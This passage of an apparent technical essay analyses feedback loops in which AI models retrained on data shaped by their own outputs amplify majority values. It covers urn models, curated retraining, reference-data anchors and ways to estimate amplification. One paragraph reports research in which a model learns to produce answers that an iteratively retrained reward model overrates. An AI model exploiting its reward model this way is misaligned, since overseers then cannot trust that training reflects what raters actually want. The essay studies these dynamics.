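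Neither outcome has to be better than the other. Arthur points out that small subsidies to the loser achieve nothing after lock-in, because the winner's advantage keeps growing, and that a subsidy large enough to work would swing the whole market the other way. If payoffs don't depend on earlier adoptions, people ignore each other and the market splits evenly, whereas in a Pólya urn everyone copies and the split is random.

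Some of Arthur's assumptions fit how the public adopts a model's values, but several do not. His adopters choose once and never switch, whereas people can change their minds about end-of-life care. A text that stays in a corpus, however, is much like one of his adopters' permanent choices. His adopters also arrive one at a time and know the current state of the market, but millions of people use the same model before the next one reflects any change in their views.

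The payoff assumption is less certain. The encyclopedia article *path dependence* gives the example of railway track gauge, which is worth more to each railway when more connecting railways use it. A value may likewise be worth more to each person when more people hold it, if people want to agree with their neighbours, although the example loop amplifies majorities even without that wish. But social influence doesn't always amplify a lead. Franchini cites experiments in which a less appealing option lost an artificial head start, which suggests that people's independent judgement can act as an anchor.

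Two other assumptions make lock-in more likely in Arthur's model than in a loop of AI and public values. Arthur lets payoffs rise without limit, and he notes that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption level off. An AI model's exaggeration levels off because the model cannot favour A in more than 100% of its answers. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns or manipulates the technologies, whereas AI developers can deliberately change the answers their models give.

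Critics of lock-in theories object that if a locked-in outcome is clearly worse than an available alternative, someone can profit by organising a switch, so the lock-in may be possible to undo. This is less reassuring when the outcome is a set of values, because people on each side may believe their own is better.

### What happens when developers discard old data

The urn results so far assume that the developer keeps every text. Suppose instead that the developer discards the corpus after each round and collects M new texts, each of which expresses A with probability F(x). For a given x, the random error then has the same size in every round. With M = 100, its standard deviation is about five percentage points near an even split and about three near the attractors.

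Whether new texts are added to the old ones or replace them changes the outcome even for a model that copies its data exactly. When texts accumulate, both values survive, in shares set by chance. When each round's texts replace the last, a value's share drifts randomly until it reaches 0 or 1, and without an anchor it stays there. Starting from an even split with 100 texts per round, one value disappears after about 140 rounds on average.

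With an anchor, neither value can disappear for good, and the loop can leave an attractor without any change in its settings. A chance run of texts for B can move public support for A from 0.882 to below 0.5, and the loop map then pulls it down to 0.118. A later run of texts for A can bring it back. The next table gives rough estimates of how long the example loop stays near one attractor before moving to the other, based on a standard approximation for small noise.

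| Independent texts per round | Average stay near one attractor |
|---|---|
| 50 | several hundred rounds |
| 100 | about 5,000 rounds |
| 200 | about 400,000 rounds |
| 1,000 | more than 10²⁰ rounds |

The length of the stay grows exponentially with the number of texts, so ordinary sampling error in practice could never move a loop with millions of independent texts. The loop could be moved by an event that pushes many texts in the same direction, such as a war, a scandal or new instructions to the people who rate a model's answers, because collecting more texts doesn't average out the effect. If such events shift the public by about five points in a typical round, they have roughly the same effect as the sampling error in the 100-text row, however large the corpus is.

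A developer who keeps some old data reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. If half the weight in each round goes to the old corpus and half to 100 new texts, the average stay at one stable outcome rises from about 5,000 rounds to nearly a million. The outcome becomes permanent only if the weight of new data keeps shrinking, as it does when the developer keeps adding equal batches to the corpus forever. Which case is closest to laboratory practice is an empirical question.

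### Several attractors but one long-run distribution

When new data replace old data, the loop is a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state (Pal and Mesikepp, 2025, *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods*). In the example loop, F is never 0 or 1, so a single round could produce any profile from any other. A finite Markov chain with this property has exactly one long-run distribution. After enough rounds, the probability of the public having any given profile no longer depends on where it started.

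So even in a loop with two attractors, the starting point can have no effect on long-run behavior. With an evenly split anchor, the loop spends half of its time on each side in the long run. If the anchor leans slightly, with s = 0.6, and each round has 100 texts, the loop spends about 99% of its time near the upper attractor. But a public that starts near the lower one stays there for roughly 800 rounds on average.

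With lasting noise, a loop therefore has several attractors if it stays near each one for much longer than it takes to settle there. In the 100-text case, a small gap from 0.882 halves in about four rounds, and the public then stays nearby for thousands of rounds. If a typical stay lasted only ten rounds, it would be more accurate to say that the public has one widely scattered range of values. An observer who has seen only twenty rounds could easily mistake a loop that switches once in a thousand rounds for one that never switches.

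## Worked case: retraining on outputs that users choose

Researchers have analysed and run a loop that closely resembles the example loop. A model offers several outputs, a user picks one, and the picks train the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) introduces this loop with the example of Midjourney, an image generator that answers each request with four pictures. The user asks for a larger version of the one they like best, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures.

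### Picks under fixed preferences

Suppose that the model produces output x with probability p(x), and that users attach a reward R(x) to it, a number for how much they like it. The model draws K outputs independently. The user picks one of them, with probabilities proportional to e^R, so an output whose reward is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely to win. If the next model reproduces the picks exactly, its probabilities are

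p′(x) = p(x) H(x)

Here H(x) is K times the chance that x wins when it appears beside K − 1 random outputs from the model. Outputs with a chance of winning above 1/K have an H above 1 and gain share. Since H is never more than K, one round can at most multiply an output's share by K.

With two values and K = 2, the formula becomes very simple. Let c be the chance that a user who sees one answer of each kind picks A. The model's share for A then follows

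x′ = x + (2c − 1) x (1 − x)

If c is 0.6, A's share rises from 50% to 95% in 14 rounds and approaches 100%, even though users choose A only 60% of the time. The curve lies above the diagonal everywhere between 0 and 1, so the loop has a single attractor, which it approaches from every start except a model that never produces A.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that with any number of outputs, the model also concentrates on those with the highest reward. In each round, the average of e^R rises by at least a fixed multiple of its variance, so the process can stop only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep the relative shares they had in the first model, so the possible mixes of them form a line of neutral fixed points.

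When K is very large, t rounds of picking have the same effect as one round of ideal preference training with a penalty of strength 1/t for drifting from the first model. After ten rounds, the effective penalty is a tenth of what it was after one, although no developer decided to weaken it.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add random variation in taste and find that the model still concentrates on the outputs with the highest average appeal, so disagreement among users does not protect less popular outputs. They also show that a small change in rewards can completely replace the final outcome if other outputs are nearly as popular. In the two-value case, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the end point from all A to all B. The end point is extremely sensitive to preferences, but the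 loop still has one attractor for any given preferences.

### How much reference data guarantees one outcome

Developers can mix the picks with a fixed set of reference data. If η is the share of training data that comes from picks, the update becomes

p′(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p(x) H(x)

The reference share, 1 − η, works like the anchor weight k, except that it acts on the model and affects the public only through the model.

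Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop has exactly one fixed point, and reaches it from every start, if the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for K = 2 and 75% for K = 4. Suppose two models differ by a distance d, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. One can pair their draws so that each pair differs with probability d. The chance that any of K pairs differ is at most Kd, so the distance between the distributions of users' picks is also at most Kd. Picks make up a share η of the next training set, so the distance between the two models' next training sets is at most ηKd. If ηK is below 1, the update is a contraction and Banach's theorem applies.

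Under the same condition, small errors in the rewards have a limited effect on the model. With K = 4 and 90% reference data, the theorem implies that changing every reward by up to 0.1 moves the model by less than two percentage points, however long the loop runs.

The threshold is a worst case, and some loops need less reference data to have a single attractor. In the two-value example with c = 0.6 and evenly split reference data, any positive reference share is enough. The model settles at 97.5% for A with 1% reference data, at 79% with 10%, and at 55% with 50%. For the general case with finite K, Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges below the threshold.

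Zhao and colleagues also study infinite K, an idealisation that removes the randomness of sampling. In this case, any positive reference share is enough, provided that the reference data include some of the most popular outputs. It would be odd for retraining to need 75% reference data when users choose among four outputs but almost none when they choose among infinitely many. The rising threshold probably comes from the method of proof, and they list the mismatch as an open question.

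### When preferences follow the model

So far the users' tastes have stayed fixed, which leaves out half of the feedback loop. Wei and colleagues let them move. They describe each output by a list of features, φ(x), scaled to length 1, which might record the tone or topic of a text. Users' preferences are a similar list, w. The reward of an output is the overlap between the two lists, and a parameter τ sets how sharply users choose. Each round has two steps:

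p′(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p(x) H(x)

w′ = (1 − β) w + β φ̄(p′)

First the developer trains a new model on the reference data and the users' picks, with H now depending on w. Then users' preferences move a fraction β of the way towards φ̄(p′), the average features of the new model's output. The adaptation rate β has much the same role as the reliance b.

Without reference data, any single output x can be an equilibrium. Once the model produces only x and users' preferences match φ(x), there is no other output for users to choose or for their preferences to follow.

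Whether the loop returns to such an equilibrium depends on the reward gap γ, the difference in reward between x and its closest competitor when preferences match φ(x) exactly. The gap equals 1 if no other output shares any features with x. Wei and colleagues show that lock-in is guaranteed if preferences start within γ/4 of φ(x) and the model already produces x with a probability above 1 − γ/8. Even in the best case, γ = 1, x must make up more than 87.5% of the model's output. With K = 2 and τ = 5, a further requirement raises this to more than 99.99%.

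The true basins can be much larger. With two values that share no features, K = 2, and no reference data, the equations make the even split unstable for any β above 0. If one value gains a small lead in the model, preferences shift toward it, which enlarges the lead. Slow adaptation delays this but does not prevent it.

### The size of the contraction condition

With reference data, Wei and colleagues prove that the coupled loop has one attractor if

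η(Lp + 2Lw) < 1

Lp limits how much the picks can change per unit change in the model, and Lw limits how much they can change per unit change in preferences. The paper sets Lp = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and Lw = 2τe^(4τ). Both bounds grow exponentially with τ. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, η must be below about 10⁻¹⁰, so a developer with 5,000 training examples per round could include at most about one user-selected output every two million rounds.

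The condition is much stricter than necessary. When τ = 0, for example, users pick at random, so their picks reproduce the model's output distribution. Any nonzero share of reference data would then give a single attractor, but the formula still requires more than 83%.

Combining the two papers' results gives a far better condition for small K. The pairing argument of Zhao and colleagues lets K replace Lp. A change of size d in preferences alters the probability of any set of picks by at most τd/2, so τ/2 can replace Lw. The condition becomes η(K + τ) < 1. At τ = 5, this allows a share of picks up to about 14% for K = 2 and 11% for K = 4. The condition doesn't help when K is infinite, as in the main experiments of Wei and colleagues.

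### The image experiments

Wei and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They simulated the users. An image classifier supplied the features, a formula made the picks, and the researchers set how fast preferences changed. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 candidates, the formula selected 5,000, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 pictures. They used τ = 5 and β = 0.01.

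When the training set contained only outputs that users had picked, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share from about 10% to above 95%, while an initial preference for cats moved the model towards cats. When 90% of each training set was reference data with equal numbers from every class, the classes stayed close to equal under both initial preferences. Wei and colleagues interpret the first two runs as lock-in that depends on the initial preference, and the other two as convergence to a unique equilibrium.

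The proof doesn't cover either pair. Airplanes began at about 10% of the output, far below the 87.5% that the lock-in theorem requires. The synthetic share of 0.1 was about a billion times the limit for a unique equilibrium. A more serious problem is that the simulated preferences hardly moved, because at β = 0.01 they can close at most about 18% of their gap to the model's output in 20 rounds.

Fixed preferences would have produced much the same results. A loop whose users always prefer airplanes has one attractor, all airplanes, and a loop whose users always prefer cats has one, all cats. The runs may therefore show two loops with one attractor each. The 90% runs have a related weakness, because the models converged while their users' preferences mostly did not. Both models produced nearly the same mix of pictures, so about four fifths of the original difference between the two sets of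 preferences must have remained at round 20.

We can solve the equations for this setup directly if each picture's features point only to its own class. The table compares preferences that stay fixed on airplanes with preferences that have had time to follow the model.

| Reference share | Airplane share with preferences fixed on airplanes | Long-run outcome when preferences follow the model |
|---|---|---|
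| 90% | 19% | every class at 10% |
| 50% | 55% | every class at 10%, or any one class at 50% |
| 20% | 82% | any one class at 82% |
| 0% | 100% | any one class at 100% |

So the idealised loop has a single attractor at 90% reference data, even though the published condition fails there by a factor of a billion. The loop also shows hysteresis, because the equal mix is stable when the reference share is above about 33%, and attractors dominated by one class exist when it is below about 57%. A developer who slowly reduced the reference share would see little change until it reached one third, when one class would rise to about 69%. To restore the equal mix, the developer would then have to raise the reference share above about 57%.

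One run in the appendix tests the feedback more directly. With β = 0.3, preferences can close more than 99% of the gap in 20 rounds, so the initial taste for airplanes could not have lasted by itself. Preferences first drifted towards an even mix, which weakened the selection. But airplanes were already becoming more common, and this pulled preferences back towards them and restarted the concentration, more slowly than before. Here the model's output did sustain the preference that favoured it, as an attractor of the coupled loop requires. However, the appendix reports this run only for the airplane start. A matching run from the cat start would be much stronger evidence of two attractors.

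The other experiments add less on this point. A second image generator produced 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in three runs. Its pictures also became blurrier, which is a separate and well-known effect of training on synthetic data. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produced more than 90% sports stories after ten rounds with an initial preference for sports, and an initial preference for science and technology had a similar effect. All these runs used β = 0.01, so preferences could close less than a tenth of the gap.

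Retraining also had a weaker effect in the experiment than the equations predict. With τ = 1 and no reference data, airplanes should pass 95% within six rounds, but the classes stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds. The equations assume that each new model matches its training data exactly, while brief fine-tuning probably moves a real model only part of the way. Estimates of amplification based on the selection rule alone could therefore be far too high.

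### Choosing the reference data

If reference data can determine the outcome, a developer can choose that data to protect particular outputs. Wei and colleagues set a target of at least 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and assumed that pictures of these classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as pictures of airplanes or cars. They then searched for the cheapest reference set that met the target.

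| Reference data | Reference share | Cost per round | Protected classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of every class | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
| Equal numbers of every class | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

Both the designed mix and the equal mix met the target, but the designed mix needed a third less reference data. The designed mix consisted almost entirely of the four protected classes, at about 24% each, which guarantees each of them a minimum share of the training set. If a third of the training data is reference data and 24% of that is frogs, then frogs make up at least 8% of the training set even if users never pick one.

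This minimum holds in every round for any preferences, so it doesn't depend on the loop having one attractor. The same idealised equations give several attractors for the designed mix, including one with about 65% airplanes and another with about 65% cats. In the airplane case, birds, cats, deer and dogs disappear because the reference set contains none of them. A developer could protect a list of named values, and which value dominates the rest could still depend on where the loop starts.

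The method worked less well for text. Wei and colleagues tried to keep world news at 15% of GPT-2's output and raised the target in their calculation to allow for the model's imperfect learning. The designed mix still reached only 14%, at a cost of 26,250, while an equal mix reached 12% at a cost of 10,938. GPT-2 did not reproduce an equal mix of topics even when trained on nothing else, so the composition of reference data does not reliably predict what a language model will produce.

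### From image classes to values

Reference data should play the same role for values in language models, because the argument requires only that users' picks leave part of the training data unchanged. The particular percentages should not carry over, because values can overlap more than image categories do. An image is usually of a cat or an airplane, but one answer about end-of-life care can give weight to both the patient and the family. Overlapping values have a smaller reward gap. If two values share 90% of their features in Wei and colleagues' measure, γ falls to 0.1, and the lock-in guarantee applies only if one of them starts above 98.75%.

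Using a single list of preferences for the whole public is a larger simplification. Suppose that 60% of users always pick an answer that favours A if they see one, and the other 40% do the same for B. With two answers per request and no reference data, A still takes over completely. With four, the loop settles at about 68% for A from any start that includes both values. B survives because its supporters pick it whenever they see it, and four answers give it more chances to appear when it is rare. In this example, with K answers per request, a minority value survives if more than 1/K of users hold it, which is 25% for K = 4. The random variation that Zhao and colleagues study doesn't have this effect, because they draw it afresh for every output, so no group consistently wants B.

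Wei and colleagues propose an extension with separate groups but leave open whether the groups' preferences would stay different. Under their update rule, the preferences converge if all groups adapt at the same rate to one shared model. The model pulls every group towards the same point, so the difference between any two groups shrinks by a fraction β each round, whatever the model produces. At β = 0.01, the difference halves about every 69 rounds. The minority's protection would then fade along with its distinct preferences, unless its members also learned from something other than the model.

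## Estimating how strongly model retraining amplifies majority values

In the image experiments, retraining amplified users' picks less than the equations predicted, so the sharpening exponent a has to be measured rather than calculated from a formula. The model's half of the loop is comparatively easy to measure because a developer can choose the training data and count the model's answers.

### Reading the exponent from an experiment

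The curve g(x) becomes a straight line in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a share divided by the remaining share. If x is A's share in the training data and m is its share in the model's answers, then

ln(m / (1 − m)) = c + a ln(x / (1 − x))

The slope of this line is a. The intercept c is the model's *lean*, its tendency to favour A even when the data are evenly split. The example loop has no lean.

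To estimate both numbers, a developer trains several copies of one model on data that differ only in A's share, say 35%, 50% and 65%. The developer then asks each copy new questions about the same value, without hinting at a view, and fits a line to the results.

Suppose 60% of the data and 69% of the answers favour A. The log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 for the data and ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.800 for the answers. If the model has no lean, a is 0.800/0.405, or about 2.

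One run isn't enough to establish that the lean is zero, because a model with a = 1 and a lean of 0.395 would also turn 60% into 69%. A second, mirrored run with 40% of the data for A can distinguish the two explanations. Sharpening would lower A's share to 31%, while the lean would raise it to about 50%.

With the example's other settings, a lean towards A above about 0.79 removes the attractor on the B side, even though a is still 2. A model with a lean of about 0.79 would favour A in 69% of its answers when the public is evenly divided.

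Sampling error is largest when the data are close to an even split. With 1,000 independent answers, the 95% margin on a is about ±0.3 for a 60/40 split and ±0.6 for 55/45. The example loop has two attractors when a is above 1.26, so a measured value of 2 would be enough to conclude that there are two, but 1.4 would be too close to the threshold.

Pooling questions can hide amplification completely. Suppose that 60% of people favour A on each of 50 questions, and 60% favour B on each of another 50. Support for A averages 50% over all 100 questions. A model that always gives the majority's answer would also choose A half the time, so it would appear to match the public exactly even though it never gives the minority's answer. The developer therefore needs to compare the model's shares with the public's on each question separately.

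### Text and ratings both carry the majority view

A's share can enter training through the text that a model learns from or through the raters who compare its answers. Slocum and colleagues' formula multiplies the two effects, and with a neutral reference model it gives a = 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from that model. If the reference model instead reproduces the public's shares, and the raters have the same shares, the exponents add up:

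a = 1 + 1/λ

A change in public values eventually reaches both the raters and the text, so modeling the feedback loop requires the sum 1 + 1/λ. An experiment that varies only one of them would measure only one term of that sum (1/λ for the raters, 1 for the text).

Amplification can occur even if raters have no preference between the two values. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer as its true quality plus a weight, α, times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. Ideal preference training then raises the reference model's probabilities to the power

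γ = 1 + α/λ

among answers of equal true quality. The derivation does therefore give a power law with an exponent above 1 whenever α is positive.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more typical one tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one large base model to measure typicality and at 0.65 using another.

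With α = 0.57 and a penalty of 0.1, the formula would give an exponent of 6.7. That number shouldn't be used in the feedback loop, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) and the dataset's rating scale, while the formula requires the log-probability of a whole answer and the reward model's scale. Typicality also depends on wording as much as opinion. A minority view in ordinary prose may look more typical than a majority view in odd prose, so the bias could favour majority values less than it favours stock phrases.

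### Preference training on divided labels

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran the closest experiment to the one described above. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with one answer for each side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained reward models on labels that favoured one side on 55%, 75% or 100% of the questions, then used those reward models to train the open model Llama-3.1. They did this for both sides of six disagreements, for a total of twelve runs at each percentage.

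The table shows how often the final model preferred the favoured side on new questions. The values of a come from applying the log-odds formula to these percentages as if they were shares of answers.

| Labels for the favoured side | Result with penalty 0.2 | Implied a | Result with penalty 0.001 | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 47% | −0.6 | 70% | 4.2 |
| 75% | 58% | 0.3 | 93% | 2.4 |
| 100% | 52% | none | 92% | none |

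With the stronger penalty, the labels had little effect. Even with unanimous labels, the models stayed on whichever side the base model preferred, so the average over mirrored runs was near 50%. With the weaker penalty, a 75% majority had the same effect as unanimity.

The implied exponents are rough, and probably too high in the right-hand columns. Dierking and colleagues counted a question for the favoured side whenever the model found that side's answer more probable than the other, so a model that gave it 55% of the probability on every question would score 100%. Each training question also had a single label, whereas real raters disagree about the same question. By the end of training, the two answer letters together held less than 40% of the model's probability in most settings, so the comparison leaves out most of what the model might have written.

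The results show that the minority lost most of its influence in the reward model, before anyone trained the language model. Reward models trained on labels split 75/25 scored the majority's answer higher on at least 83% of new questions, for every disagreement and whichever side was the majority. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled preferences, since each preference then counts in proportion to how often it appears.

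The experiment also gives a reason not to use the ideal formula as a forecast. Under the usual model of comparisons, a reward model that fitted a 75/25 split exactly would score the majority's answer ln 3, or 1.10, higher than the other. The median gaps in the experiment were between 0.03 and 0.26. At a penalty of 0.2, an exact fit would multiply the odds of the majority's answer by 243, but gaps of this size multiply them by between 1.2 and 3.7. A weak penalty therefore doesn't imply an exponent as large as 1/λ unless the reward model has learned how large the majority is.

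### What finished models do when people disagree

Outsiders can measure only the output of commercial models and must estimate public opinion from surveys. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 scenarios in which someone seeks advice and must choose between two actions. Ten people judged each scenario, and 25 language models answered each one 20 times.

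Where people split about evenly, an average of more than 91% of a model's answers recommended the same action. Taubenfeld and colleagues also took one answer from each of ten models of different families, and on average more than 83% of those answers recommended the same action. If the models had chosen by independent coin tosses, the average would have been about 62%, so they clearly shared a preference.

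No exponent can turn an exactly even split into 91%, because g(0.5) is 0.5 for every a. Either the models lean, or the public's true split was not even. With ten judges, an even split has a standard error of 16 percentage points. If the public's true share were 60%, an exponent of about 5.7 would turn it into 91%. A lean of 2.3 would turn an even split into 91% without any sharpening.

These explanations predict different numbers of attractors in the example loop. An exponent of 5.7 would give it two. A lean of 2.3 would give it one, on the side the model leans toward, because 2.3 is about three times the lean needed to remove the second attractor at a = 2. The survey comparison can't distinguish the explanations, because nobody varied the training data.

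Some of the effect must be lean, because a positive exponent can enlarge a majority but never reverse one. Even some of the largest models recommended the opposite action in 15% to 20% of scenarios where at least eight of ten people agreed. The instructions also told the models to commit to one action, which ruled out the balanced answers they might otherwise have given.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports similar concentration in a simpler task. When asked to choose evenly among options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, which the paper attributes to training after the initial learning from text. In a comparison of ten survey questions in *SocioBench* (2025), most models exaggerated the skew in people's answers, but Qwen3-32B tended to spread its answers more evenly than people did, as a model with *a*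 below 1 would.

The type of prompt also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, which recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. The models had retained information about less common answers that they rarely gave when asked for just one. An exponent measured with one type of prompt therefore applies only to that type of use.

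The *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, has a similar effect. If a single choice determines which value an answer favours, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T. A model with a = 1 at the standard temperature of 1 would have a = 2 at a temperature of 0.5, so a company could change the feedback loop without retraining the model.

### Amplification over repeated training

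The idea that a model amplifies majorities less when it reproduces the proportions in its training data goes back to *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022). Their example is a set of photographs of healthcare workers who could be either nurses or doctors, in a dataset with twice as many nurses. A classifier that always picks the more likely label would label them all nurses, and adding those labels to the next dataset would raise the share of nurses. A model that labels a random two thirds of them nurses would keep the ratio the same.

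In their model, each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. If training never moves the model's shares more than δ away from those in its data, the total drift stays below

δ (m + k) / m

however many rounds follow. At a = 2, the curve g departs from the data by up to 15 percentage points. If people label four fifths of the new examples, the drift can't exceed 19 points. If they label a tenth, the limit is 150 points, which rules out nothing.

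Taori and Hashimoto's experiments are consistent with the general claim. When they repeatedly retrained language models on the models' own output, toxicity and repetition increased, but much less when the model sampled its text than when it searched for the most probable continuation. However, their analysis assumes that new human labels always come from the same distribution, which limits how far the model can drift. The bound would not hold if the public adopted the model's values.

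Selection by a judge with fixed preferences can look like majority amplification. In a five-week project from July 2026, a researcher gave two small open models a measurable value, such as a preference for risky gambles. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those.

Multiplying the spread of the value among the six answers by the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences predicted how far the kept answers differed from the full set. This product accounted for 80% of the variation over 367 rounds. Forecasts that used only first-round measurements missed a run's final value by 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for forecasts that assumed no change.

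Suppose that 60% of the answers to a prompt are risky and the correlation is 0.2. The spread is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, so the risky share among the kept answers should be about 10 percentage points higher, at 70%. This is close to the 69% that the example model produces from 60%, but the same judge would also raise 40% to about 50%. In log-odds, the slope is 1.04 and the lean is 0.41, so the judge barely amplifies majorities.

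The judge's correlation drifted because it depended on the answers available. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this drift sent some runs up and others down. We would expect this kind of split near a boundary between basins, but the runs were short and involved no people, so they don't establish that such a boundary existed.

The lean can also grow with repeated retraining. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study preference training in which developers retrain the reward model on answers from the current language model. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and these answers then fill the next round's training data. They show that standard training ignores how current answers affect the next reward model, and they propose a correction that penalises answers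 likely to make the reward model's errors worse.

They tested this on a language model with about a billion parameters, using another small model in place of human raters. After 500 rounds, an independent judge preferred the corrected model's answers in 63% of decided comparisons. That version needed access to the true preferences when selecting answers, and a version without that access won 55%. The comparison shows that the correction helps, but not that uncorrected training left the model worse than it started. It also concerns errors about what raters want, which may have nothing to do with the majority's values. For the loop, this means that a lean measured in one round could underestimate the lean in the tenth.

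### Anchors on the model's side

The example's only anchor so far acts on the public, but an anchor can also act on the model by fixing a share h of its answers regardless of public opinion. With k = 0.05, b = 0.2, a = 2 and an evenly split anchor, the second attractor disappears when h exceeds about 37%. An anchor acting directly on the public would need a total weight of only 1/6 to have the same effect. The model's anchor must be heavier because it affects people only through their reliance on the model.

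**Older human text.** Text written before people used language models can't have changed in response to them, so it is the most independent of the candidates. But it also preserves the values of its time, so anchoring the loop strongly to it would pull the public towards the past. Newer text is less independent because it can include machine output. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried about training on their own systems' output.

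Choosing which old texts to keep can reintroduce the feedback. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated a filter that compared generated data with a limited reference sample and kept what resembled it. The smallest group in the data shrank even when old data stayed in the training set. When new data replaced the old, the group vanished or nearly vanished. The simulations used artificial distributions rather than opinions, but a developer who uses a current model to decide which old texts to keep faces a similar problem.

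*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards a single answer. It argues that a penalty for departing from a reference model counteracts this pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. If the reference model is fixed, the penalty opposes the pressure equally in every round. But *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* describes developers who periodically replace the reference with a newer model, and lists methods that use earlier trained models or moving averages of them. Widely used open-source training tools include an option to update the reference.

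A penalty that keeps the change in each round small limits the total change only if the reference model stays fixed. Suppose that 60% of raters favour A in every round, the penalty has a strength of 5 and the first reference model is neutral. With a fixed reference, the exponent is 0.2 and the model favours A in 52% of its answers, however often the developer retrains it. If each new model becomes the next reference, the exponent grows by 0.2 per round. After ten rounds, the exponent is 2 and A's share is 69%, and both keep rising with further retraining.

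**Written constitutions and model specifications** state how a model should behave, and developers use them to guide training or to instruct the finished model. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, has dated versions, and Dierking and colleagues cite the one of 18 August 2026. A text is fixed between revisions, so its independence from the feedback loop depends on how its authors revise it. If they consult a public that earlier models have influenced, part of the text reflects that influence.

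Suppose a specification determines a share h of the model's answers, and its fixed part is evenly split. The table gives the weight the specification needs to remove the second attractor from the example loop.

| How the authors revise the text | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| They never change it | 37% |
| Half of it follows public opinion | 49% |
| All of it follows public opinion | 74% |

The speed of revision, like the refresh rate, does not affect these thresholds. A text that wholly follows opinion can make the model's answers less exaggerated, but it cannot keep them at a position independent of opinion. Consultation may still be right because people have a claim to a say in the rules and because a fixed text gives its first authors lasting influence.

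A fixed text is also not enough if models start to apply it differently. When a model judges whether answers comply with a specification, the next model learns the judge's interpretation as well as the words. A model may also lose the ability to follow a text that conflicts with its training. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 could follow instructions to take either side on 88% of Dierking and colleagues' questions. After they trained it on one side's answers, this fell to 0.9%, because it chose the trained side whatever the instruction. Training it only to recognise which answer expressed which view largely reversed the damage. The figure rose to 95%, although the model still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions.

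Dierking and colleagues also propose a more direct remedy, where the developer sets a target for how often each view should appear and penalises departures from it. If the target has weight w, their solution multiplies the old exponent by 1 − w and adds w times the target's log-odds. A target permanently fixed at an even split needs a weight of 37%, the same as the unchanging text in the table, while one that the developer resets to current opinion needs 74%. They have tested the method in only two small settings, where it moved the model's answers closer to the target. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning can bring a model's answers close to survey shares, so a strong exponent is an avoidable result of how developers usually train models.

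### Schedules, old data and other developers' models

The exponent a describes one round of training, so its effect over a year depends on which model the developer starts each round from. If every round starts from the same reference model, training more often makes the model follow the public more closely but doesn't increase a. If each round continues from the previous model, its effect adds to that of earlier rounds, as in the example of the moving reference.

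Reusing data can make a short experiment underestimate a. If half the weight in training goes to data from earlier rounds, a change in the public's share initially has only half its full effect on the model. A developer who relates this year's change in the answers to this year's change in opinion would then find a slope of about 1 near an even split when a is 2. The rest of the effect appears as older data drop out. If the developer never discards them, it appears more and more slowly, as in the growing urn.

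Training on other developers' models can raise the exponent. If one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model instead of on human data, the two exponents multiply. Two models with a = 1.4, each of which only moderately exaggerates its own data, would produce a combined exponent of 1.96. Neither company would find this by testing its own training in isolation. Leans pass from model to model in the same way, which is one possible reason why different companies' models agreed so closely in Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios. Other possible reasons are similar human data and similar training methods.

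The raters also complicate the estimate. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and it is an open question whether these raters follow their instructions or their own values. If they follow fixed instructions, their ratings anchor the model's values. If they follow their own values, their ratings reflect an unrepresentative part of the public.

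An outsider who has only a released model cannot tell from its answers how much of the training data predates language models, how much came from competitors' models, which reference model the developer used, or how raters were divided before the developer combined their judgements. But a company could publish the mirrored test, with its slope and lean for a few contested questions, without releasing the data.

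## Estimating how strongly the public takes up a model's values

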